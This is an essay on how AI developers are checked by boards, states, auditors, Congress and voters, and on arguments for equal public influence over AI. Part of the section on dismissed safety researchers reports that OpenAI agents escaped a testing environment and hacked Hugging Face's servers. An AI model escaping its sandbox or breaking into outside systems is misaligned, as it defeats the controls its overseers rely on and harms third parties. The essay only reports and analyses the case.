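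The employees and Microsoft could have left with most of what made OpenAI valuable. Because this coalition could do better by breaking away, the board's legal power was of little use against it. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Loyalty to Altman and the board's failure to explain itself may have mattered just as much.

The episode is a poor test of whether a board could stop an unsafe release, because a later review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety.

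State officials had more success with OpenAI's restructuring. In December 2024 the company planned to end the nonprofit's control. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. Under the final terms of October 2025, the nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. A safety committee can halt a release, and directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' interests in safety decisions.

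This is fairly good evidence that an outside check changed the outcome, since OpenAI itself gave the talks as a reason. Former employees and Elon Musk, who was suing the company, were pressing for the same thing, so the attorneys general may not have been the only cause. The boards of the nonprofit and the company had nearly the same members, which makes it less likely that one will restrain the other. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

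#### Anthropic's trust

A separate trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they have less reason than investors to favour a profitable but dangerous release. They also have less to lose by staying quiet, and Madison might have doubted that disinterest would be enough to make them oppose such a release.

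Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so no single investor could override the trust, but nearly all of them together could. The directors it elects could also face the problem OpenAI's board had if they dismissed a founder whom most employees wanted to follow.

#### The dismissal of three safety researchers

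Employees can act as a check by telling outsiders about problems. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that several of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

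OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

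Outsiders cannot judge OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers without knowing what the researchers shared, which OpenAI had not disclosed when the news broke, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, since a secret method could help a rival or an attacker. But outside evaluators learn a great deal from employees, who will say less if they think they could be fired for talking. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement, which could happen whatever OpenAI's motive was.

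### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, two days before the dismissals became public, OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on outside evaluators. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed it, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI in general.) The six companies agreed to four layers of control and audit.

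| Layer | Task | Who appoints it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | The company |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | The company |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | The company |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure that someone acts on them | The company's board |

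Several layers are much safer than one only if they fail independently. Suppose each layer would miss a serious problem one time in five. If they failed independently, all four would miss the same problem about once in 625 times. If the last three layers rely on what the first one reports, they will miss whatever it misses, so all four will miss the problem one time in five.

Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor that wants the company's business next year also has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent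 less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although it acknowledges that laws may follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, according to Basu. The Accord also sets no limit on the speed of development, so Gan doubts that it will slow the race.

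The government followed up on 3 December, when its AI task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for safety controls by the end of 2026. It is to have minimum standards for those controls in place by the end of January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to hold the first board review by then, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

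These dates make it easier to notice if a company breaks a commitment. They don't show that the Accord has changed what the companies do, since OpenAI, for one, was working with an outside evaluator before it signed. Stronger evidence would be an auditor finding a serious fault and a company delaying a release because of it.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In the most prominent dispute of 2026 between a developer and the US government, the developer tried to restrain the government. Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense in July 2025, refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

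In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth set Anthropic a deadline of 27 February, and the company refused the day before. He then formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

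The department said it worried that Anthropic might withdraw its model at a critical moment. It cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic replied that it had no remote off-switch.

The department had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The California ruling of August 2026 set aside one designation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority held that the law covers anyone able to manipulate a product so that it stops working, even with good intentions, and that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version. It also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not to punish the company for supporting AI regulation.

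Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive sabotage and did not apply to a supplier that openly enforces limits on how its product is used. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation.

Anthropic kept its limits and lost the military's business. The government lost access to Claude but could still pursue the uses Anthropic had refused if another developer agreed to support them. One supplier's refusal is therefore a weak check on the government unless its rivals also refuse or have nothing as good to offer.

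The dispute did not cripple Anthropic. The original contract was worth less than 0.2 percent of what the company raised from investors in November, although the designation also limits how defence contractors can use Claude. A smaller developer that depended on military work might have given in, and the public might never have heard about the disagreement.

The case also shows how one official can have several kinds of power over a company. The department drew many of its reasons from a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who is also a vice chair of the task force that sets the Accord's deadlines. Amodei signed the Accord four days after Anthropic lost its appeal. No public evidence shows that the dispute influenced his decision, but any company will find it harder to argue with officials about safety when those officials can exclude it from government work.

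### When the checkers want the same thing

Checks can also fail without a dispute, because the party with the power to object would rather go ahead.

Investors are the clearest example of a group that was told about the danger but had little reason to act on it. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". About six weeks later, investors bought more than $119 billion of Anthropic's shares.

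The investors may still have believed it. Suppose their shares are worth 20, and a new model would raise that value by 10 if all goes well but has a 5 percent chance of causing damage worth 1,000. As shareholders, they can lose at most 20.

| | Expected gain | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shareholders** | 9.5 | 1 | +8.5 |
| **Everyone together** | 9.5 | 50 | −40.5 |

Shareholders therefore favour a release that is bad for society as a whole. Making the company liable would not fully solve the problem, because a company worth 20 cannot pay for damage of 1,000. Compulsory insurance might help more, since an insurer that had to cover the damage would have its own reason to inspect the model.

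Altman seems to think going public would make this pressure worse. He said OpenAI would delay its own public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Yet OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it would still have shareholders to satisfy.

Regulators can also come to share the industry's interests, which economists call regulatory capture. This doesn't require bribery, since a regulator may depend on companies for information or hope to work for them later. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. This makes sense because they know the technology best, but it also lets them favour standards they already meet. Elected officials have a further reason to keep the industry happy, because it spends money on elections. A series in the newsletter Transformer predicts that AI money in the 2028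 election will far exceed what was spent on the 2026 midterms (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

A government that buys AI has mixed motives. It can influence developers without a new law by making safety tests a condition of purchase. But it also wants the most capable systems quickly, and in the dispute with Anthropic the department used its buying power to remove limits on how it could use AI. On the day of the Accord, Trump also launched an AI-powered website for federal services. As a government relies more on such systems, ordering a developer to switch one off disrupts more of the government's own work.

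If the government also took a 5 percent stake in the leading companies, as OpenAI has suggested, it would be their regulator, customer and part-owner. In the evolutionary models, regulators enforce the rules when they benefit from doing so, but here the government could benefit from leniency in three ways.

### Congress and the voters

The public would bear most of the damage from a disaster, so it has the most reason to want strict enforcement. Surveys show strong support for it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of Americans wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, while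 12 percent wanted less.

*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that majorities in both parties, 86 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans, thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

Congress had not turned this into law by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes Congress as lacking consensus and the president as opposed to regulation.

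Three stronger proposals were under consideration by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare the proposals.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | A Democrat |
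| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | A Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Safety standards, and limits on the growth of capabilities if the regulator sets them | Two Democrats and a Republican |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the common rule in Gan's model, because it could slow every American developer at once. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Government staff would depend less on a company's goodwill than the Accord's auditors do, though companies could still capture them, or a president who wanted a model released could pressure them.

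None of the three would override stronger state laws, so states could still act if the federal regulator did not. By contrast, the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original bill, has not formally joined the revised version.

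Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027, but the president can veto their bills, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. It can still investigate companies without the president's signature. In early December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of the company's chips to China, which he said he had not known about. Congress could also subpoena Nvidia's board. Hearings can expose a problem and embarrass a company, but they can't impose a safety standard.

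Voters can't easily use elections to influence AI policy. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, so neither party had a clear advantage. Voters also choose candidates for many reasons. Navigator Research found that more people wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but that it still ranked below issues such as inflation. A politician can therefore disagree with most voters about AI and lose few votes over it.

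The public also puts the most trust in independent experts, who have the least formal power. In Navigator Research's survey, people's preferred regulators were experts from outside both the government and the industry. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would give such experts a role, but neither is law.

The contrast with data centers suggests that the public needs leverage to check developers. Local groups have blocked or delayed dozens of projects, while much larger national majorities had not secured any federal safety standard for advanced AI by the end of the year. A town council can refuse a permit, and a few hundred angry residents can decide who sits on the council. The comparison isn't perfect, because residents may care more about noise and electricity bills than about AI safety, and a national law needs agreement from many more people. But the public was far more effective where it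 could withhold something developers needed.

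## Should influence be equal rather than proportional to bargaining power?

Towns and workers can bargain for influence over AI as long as developers need something from them. Billions of other people have nothing developers need, so dividing influence by bargaining power may give them none, even though an AI disaster would harm them just as much. Egalitarians find this unjust and argue that everyone should have equal influence. They can appeal to four arguments, which support different kinds of equality.

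### Four arguments for equality

#### Risk without consent

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence might destroy humanity, she shares that risk without having agreed to it. They argue that fairness therefore entitles her to a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. They extend this argument to a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them. The principle matters most when compensation would be impossible after the harm occurs, for example because the victims would be dead.

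Bearing a risk may give someone a claim to benefits, but it does not by itself give them a say, since a company can pay people for bearing a risk without asking whether they accept it. An egalitarian could reply that such a payment is fair only if people are free to refuse the deal. But then eight billion people would each have a veto, and hardly any project would go ahead. Voting is the practical substitute, but it still lets a majority impose a risk on people who rejected it.

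Charging developers for risk can also backfire. Suppose a project costs 10, earns its developer 12, exposes other people to a risk worth 5, and brings them benefits worth 100. If the developer has to pay for the risk but gets no credit for the benefits, it would lose 3, so it will drop the project, even though the project would have produced a net gain of 97 for everyone combined. Bostrom and colleagues warn that such one-sided charges could give worse incentives than no charges at all.

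#### Affected interests

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) argue in *Democratising AI* that democratic governance of AI should make decisions reflect the will and preferences of the people they affect. This principle directly supports giving those people a say. It also applies to much more than disasters, since AI can change people's work, schools and hospitals.

However, a decision can affect people without giving them a right to vote on it. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that a woman's choice of husband may matter a lot to the suitors she rejects, but they don't get a vote. Her right to run her own life comes first, and AI companies could claim a similar right over their own property. The comparison is weak where a company's decision could kill people who have no connection with it, because property rights don't normally cover such decisions.

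AI also affects some people far more than others. A translator who loses work to AI has more at stake than a pensioner, which suggests that influence should be proportional to stakes rather than equal. But everyone has roughly the same stake in avoiding human extinction, so the case for equal votes is much stronger for decisions about catastrophic risk than for decisions about a new product.

#### Threats and fairness

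In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls denied that a division can be fair just because it reflects what each side can threaten. He was criticising Richard Braithwaite's way of dividing playing time between two neighbours who can hear each other play, a pianist, Luke, and a trumpeter, Matthew. Matthew would rather they both played at once than neither played, while Luke would rather have silence. Braithwaite's bargaining rule gives Matthew 27 evenings for every 16 of Luke's, because Matthew minds the noise less and so loses less if they fail to agree. Similarly, a government that minds a reckless AI race less than its rivals do could demand better terms for giving it up.

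Not all bargaining strength comes from threats, though. In an earlier example, a developer could get 40 units alone and a government could get 10, so the Nash solution divided 100 units between them 65 to 35. Suppose 30 of the developer's 40 units came from its ability to release an unsafe system and leave others to bear the damage. If the parties agreed to ignore that ability, both outside options would be 10 and each party would get 50. But if all 40 units came from useful work, Rawls's objection to threats would not apply, and an egalitarian would need to show that useful work doesn't earn extra influence either.

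#### The impartial observer

John Harsanyi asked what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. He argued that a rational person would want the highest average utility, which gives equal weight to everyone's utility. Rawls thought that people behind a veil of ignorance would protect the worst-off rather than take this gamble. If one policy gives 99 people 10 units of utility each and one person nothing, while another gives all 100 people 9 units, Harsanyi's chooser would pick the first policy and Rawls's would pick the second.

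Neither answer implies that everyone should have an equal say. A well-informed official could give equal weight to everyone's interests without holding a vote, and Harsanyi's observer would choose a dictatorship if it led to higher average utility. The argument also needs the premise that people without influence cannot rely on others to look after their interests. Good historical evidence supports this premise, including the rise in taxes after Britain gave more people the vote.

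Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence could weaken the practical case for voting, because it might learn what people want by observing them and might know far more than voters about how to achieve it. People might still value voting for its own sake, or they might come to see it as quaint if their votes only made things worse. But whoever controlled the system would still need a reason to act on what everyone else wants.

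### Four things called democratising AI

Companies and researchers often say that they are democratising AI, but this can mean very different things. Seger and colleagues distinguish four.

| What spreads | Example | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Affordable chatbots | A tool for discovering drugs can also help people find new toxins |
| Development | BLOOM, a language model that over 1,000 volunteers helped to build | Open models are easier to modify for harmful purposes |
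| Profits | A basic income, or the windfall clause | A badly run scheme can make inequality worse |
| Governance | Referendums and citizens' assemblies | People may vote to restrict use or development |

"Democratising AI: Multiple Meanings, Goals, and Methods" argues that spreading control over AI governance takes precedence over spreading AI's use, development and profits, because spreading those three is desirable only if the people affected would want it. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, defended his company's decision to let anyone download its image model by saying that no unelected entity should control the most powerful technology in the world. That decision spread use and development widely, but the company made it by itself.

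Such a decision is also very hard to reverse, because no later vote can recall copies that have spread around the world. Meta at first shared its LLaMA language model only with researchers and others it had vetted, but someone leaked it a week later.

*Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) finds that 75 percent of the papers it reviewed on democratising AI do not state a goal, and that the rest mainly aim for wider access and use. The four arguments for equality mostly support other goals, such as shared benefits (the argument from imposed risk) and shared governance (the argument from affected interests). None of the four arguments implies that everyone should be able to run or modify the most capable systems.

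### What happens when people are asked?

#### A constitution from the public

Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a set of written principles for how they should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) tested whether the public could write one. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults with some familiarity with generative AI, representative in age, gender, income and region. The participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, 275 rules remained.

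To choose among these, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two groups with similar opinions. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that did. A statement with 95 percent support in one group and 30 percent in the other would score 0.29, far below the cutoff of about 0.72. A statement with equal support in both groups would need about 85 percent in each to reach the cutoff. The formula resembles the Nash solution, which also multiplies the gains of each side. Because the formula gives the two groups equal weight, each member of the smaller group has more influence than each member of the larger one.

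*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, because a majority group could not adopt a principle that the other group rejected. But a minority too small to form one of the two groups has little protection. If 3 percent of each group objected to a statement on religious grounds and everyone else agreed, the statement would still score 0.94.

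Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's constitution emphasized impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Its answers were slightly less representative of American political opinions, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. This doesn't necessarily conflict with what the public wanted, since people who want an impartial AI system may not want it to share their views.

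This is good evidence that public input doesn't have to make a model less capable. It is weaker evidence that the public influenced the model, because the researchers did not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that no one had yet investigated whether such models follow specific principles. Huang and colleagues also let the model decide what to do when principles conflicted, which is where people are most likely to disagree. The participants had no say over whether Anthropic should build or release more powerful models.

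#### Choosing without knowing your position

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) put Rawls's thought experiment into practice. Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees, where some positions were much more productive than others. An AI assistant could either help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as possible for the whole group, which meant helping the best-off. Some participants chose the principle the assistant would follow before learning their position, and others chose afterwards. The other group members were bots, although participants knew this only in the fourth study.

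| Study | Participants | Design | Odds of choosing to help the worst-off, compared with people who knew their position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 times as high |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times as high |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant difference |

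The larger studies give more reliable estimates. Multiplying the odds by 2.6 would raise the share of people who help the worst-off from, say, 50 percent to 72 percent.

Participants then moved to a new position and could choose again. In the second study, some who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to gain by switching. Among them, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen to maximise the total and stood to gain by switching, only about 30 percent kept their principle, whether or not they had first chosen behind the veil.

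The veil therefore moved people towards the choice Rawls predicted and away from Harsanyi's prediction. People behind the veil also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choices, and in the first study mentioning fairness predicted those choices far better than attitude to risk did. But the fifth study suggests the effect may depend partly on describing one option as help for the "most disadvantaged", although that study may have been too small to detect an effect.

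The participants also divided benefits rather than influence. Developers and governments already know a good deal about how strong they are, so they are more like the participants who knew their position. The experiment helps explain why they might reject a division they would have considered fair before they knew their strength.

#### Assemblies and consultations

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports that discussing a policy narrowed the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group. It narrowed most when participants had first reflected on their views with an AI system's help. Their opinions changed about as much overall as other participants' did, and in the same direction on average, so the system did not seem to be steering them. But a narrower gap doesn't show that a group has reached a better decision, since people may just be conforming.

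Governments have also begun to consult the public on AI. California opened an online programme to every resident in May 2026. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most wanted the state to hold companies accountable for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and set rules for where and how AI can be used safely. Seger and colleagues think consultations like this have a weak claim to democratic legitimacy, because the people who volunteer may not represent everyone else.

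Citizens' assemblies avoid this problem by choosing members by lot, so that they resemble the population. The members hear from experts and discuss the issue before making recommendations. But *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) notes that their decisions are not always binding, and that policymakers often see only the recommendations that more than 75 percent of members support. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale of "democracy levels" to track progress towards real democratic control. In the cases above, the public has mostly given advice that developers and governments could ignore.

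### Equal votes do not settle the outcome

Even if everyone's vote counted equally, someone would still have to choose how to combine the votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this choice can matter, using an example in which 23 voters rank three options.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
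|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third method compares the options in pairs. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. To break this cycle, the method drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, so B comes first. Each option wins under one method, even though all three methods treat voters equally. Whoever chooses the method may therefore have more influence than any voter.

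AI companies already make such choices, perhaps without realising it. They often train models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, using those preferences to score answers, and teaching the model to give answers that score well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the usual way of calculating these scores works much like a Borda count, which favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. In practice, a single formula has to score every possible answer, so it can even rank one answer below another that everyone likes less.

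Comparisons like these also provide too little information for a company that wants to treat people more equally. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, but an egalitarian would prefer the first answer. If each person compares the two answers once, half will choose each answer, just as they would if nobody had a preference. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish these cases.

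Voters can also exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, which averages 5. If the first person claims to rate it 0, the average falls to 4, closer to what that person wants. Using the median removes this incentive, because it is 6 either way. Developers and states with a great deal at stake would have much stronger reasons to exaggerate than ordinary users.

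### Hard cases for equal influence

#### One country's vote

A fair vote in the United States on how fast to develop AI would exclude about 96 percent of the people a disaster would harm. A project that Americans owned equally would exclude the same people, so Bostrom estimated that its ownership would be less equal worldwide than that of the stock market. The argument from imposed risk applies equally to people in every country, so it supports a global vote or assembly.

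*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI also calls for global deliberation to be central to international AI governance. If an assembly drew 1,000 members by lot from the whole world, about 42 would be American. The United States would therefore have very little influence over a technology in which its companies lead, and might ignore the result. Members from repressive countries might also be afraid to say what they think.

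Even without legal power, an assembly could help if the AI race is a coordination game, in which governments would slow down if their rivals did. They could use the assembly's decision as a signal to act together. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the decision would make no difference, because each government would do better by racing whatever its rivals did.

#### Majorities that oppress

Equal votes can leave a minority worse off than bargaining would. A group that makes up 5 percent of the population might have significant bargaining power if its members ran the power stations, but it would lose every vote in which the other 95 percent opposed it. For example, a majority could vote to use AI to monitor members of an unpopular religion.

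Rights that no majority can remove would give better protection. DeepMind (2020) suggested that human rights could provide common principles for AI because they have wide international support and a basis in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Someone still has to interpret and enforce these rights, and giving a court that power would make influence unequal.

Requiring a large majority for each decision is another option, but like a veto, it protects people only if the default is safe. If an assembly needs 75 percent support to ban a dangerous kind of AI research, for example, just over a quarter of its members can block the ban and leave everyone exposed to the danger.

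#### Decisions too fast to debate

An assembly takes weeks or months to hear evidence and reach a decision, while a dangerous AI system might spread within hours. Bostrom and colleagues argue that governments may need to change even basic laws quickly during the transition to superintelligence, and to make global arrangements much faster than treaties allow. They could instead slow AI development enough for people to keep up.

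A third possibility is to let people decide the rules in advance and have officials apply them. For example, an assembly could require companies to shut down any system that copies itself without permission. An inspector could then order a shutdown immediately, and the assembly could review the order later. This works less well for dangers nobody foresaw, which may be common with a new technology, so officials would still need some freedom to act.

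More time would not help if AI systems could talk people into almost anything. Bostrom and colleagues call such a system a "super-persuader" and suggest that people might need an AI adviser of their own before their consent could count. The same would apply to their votes. An adviser made by a leading developer would not be independent enough to advise on regulating that developer.

#### Voters who can copy themselves

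Future digital minds might deserve votes for the same moral reasons as people. But unlike people, they could copy themselves quickly. Suppose a town has 1,000 human voters and one digital voter, and the digital voter and its copies each make one new copy every day. After ten days there are 1,024 digital voters, enough to outvote the humans, and they may all vote the same way.

Bostrom and colleagues see three unattractive options. A society could deny equal votes to some beings who are like humans in every relevant way. It could limit the creation of new beings who would qualify for a vote. Or it could accept that anyone rich enough to pay for copies can buy influence, which would preserve equality before the law but not in practice.

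One version of the first option is to split a voter's voting rights with each new being the voter creates. The 1,024 copies would then share a single vote, so copying would bring no advantage. But the same rule would apply to human children, so those from large families would start life with less influence than only children. The rule would keep family lines equal at the expense of equality among persons. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested giving more votes to minds that run on faster computers, which would stop people from gaining influence by making many slow, cheap copies. But it would also give more influence to people who could afford faster computers.

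A simpler form of the problem already exists, because one person can vote online under several names. Conitzer and colleagues describe voting methods that remove any advantage from doing this. Without such a method, an online consultation needs a reliable way to check that each account belongs to a different person, especially now that AI can write thousands of plausible comments.

### Equality and the power to refuse it

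In an earlier example, developers and a government could secure 90 of 100 units without the public, so they would leave any agreement that gave the public more than 10. An equal division would give the public about 33, so it would not last.

An egalitarian can reply that justice does not depend on what powerful people will accept. Slavery was unfair even though slaveholders would have refused to free their slaves. This is a good reason not to call the public's 10 units fair, but it does not make 33 achievable. If the stronger parties abandon an equal arrangement, the public may lose even the 10 units, along with any safety rules in the deal.

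However, an unequal division can also hurt those who impose it. Suppose the public finds its share of 10 units so unfair that its strikes and sabotage destroy 20 of the other parties' 90. The developers and the government would have 70 left, so they would do better to give the public 25 units and keep 75 in peace. Fairness can therefore affect bargaining power if people are willing and able to resist what they consider unfair. The girl in Azerbaijan cannot resist, so her share depends on whether stronger parties care about her or need the support of people who do.

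There are several ways to combine equality with bargaining, and each gives the stronger parties some reason to stay.

#### Equal benefits with unequal control

Developers and governments could keep control of AI while everyone received an equal share of the benefits. This arrangement is the most direct answer to the argument from imposed risk. It could also be safer, because those in control would have less reason to take risks if they gained no more than anyone else.

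Suppose a new system would be worth 10 units to each person if it worked, but has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in which each person would lose 1,000 units. With equal shares, everyone would expect to lose about 10 units, including the people in charge, so they would not release it. If the people in charge would instead gain 50 units each when it worked, they would expect a net gain of 29 units each and would release it.

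But developers and investors may not do the work for an equal share, and the more they get beyond that share, the weaker this effect becomes. The people in charge may also value power or fame, which dividing the money does not affect. The greatest weakness is that everyone else depends on them to keep paying. If people also have votes, they can defend their payments, for the same reasons that giving people the vote was a better commitment than promising them money.

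#### Equal minimum rights with bargaining above them

Alternatively, everyone could have the same basic rights, and the parties could bargain over everything else. Rawls's principles have a similar structure. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that he gave each person an equal right to basic liberties and allowed social and economic inequalities only if they were attached to positions open to all and were of the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Weidinger and colleagues note that earlier veil of ignorance experiments, led by Norman Frohlich, found support for a similar approach of setting a minimum for everyone and then trying to raise the total.

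For AI, the minimum could include protection from surveillance and force, a right to challenge decisions made by AI systems, and an equal vote on how much catastrophic risk developers are allowed to take. Companies and governments would still bargain over products, contracts and most of the profits. This compromise fits the four arguments best because they support equal votes mainly on matters where everyone has a similar stake. The stronger parties would also give up much less than they would under equal influence over everything.

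How high the minimum can be still depends on bargaining power, because developers and governments would have to give up far more to grant some rights than others. They would lose little by letting people challenge an automated loan decision, but a leading developer might lose the race if a public vote could halt its research. The right that matters most for preventing a disaster is therefore also the one a leading developer has most reason to refuse.

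#### Gradual movement towards equality

The parties could start by dividing influence roughly in proportion to their current strength and move towards equality on a fixed schedule. Strong parties might agree because they would lose little at first, and because nobody can be sure who will be strong in ten years. The parties would also have time to test institutions such as citizens' assemblies before relying on them for the most dangerous decisions.

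Suppose that representatives chosen by equal vote start with 20 percent of the seats on an AI regulator and gain another 5 percentage points each year. If a simple majority can cancel the increases, the other parties can do so at any time in the first six years, and they have the most reason to do it just before they lose their majority. If cancelling requires more than 80 percent of the votes, the public's representatives can block it from the start.

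Such a rule holds only while the stronger parties still need the regulator. If AI makes a developer or government much more powerful during those years, that party may ignore the regulator instead of trying to outvote the public. If the schedule moves more slowly than AI does, votes could therefore become equal only after the regulator has lost its power. The parties could reduce this danger by tying each step to progress in AI rather than to the calendar. A developer would then have to hand over more votes before it could train a more capable system.
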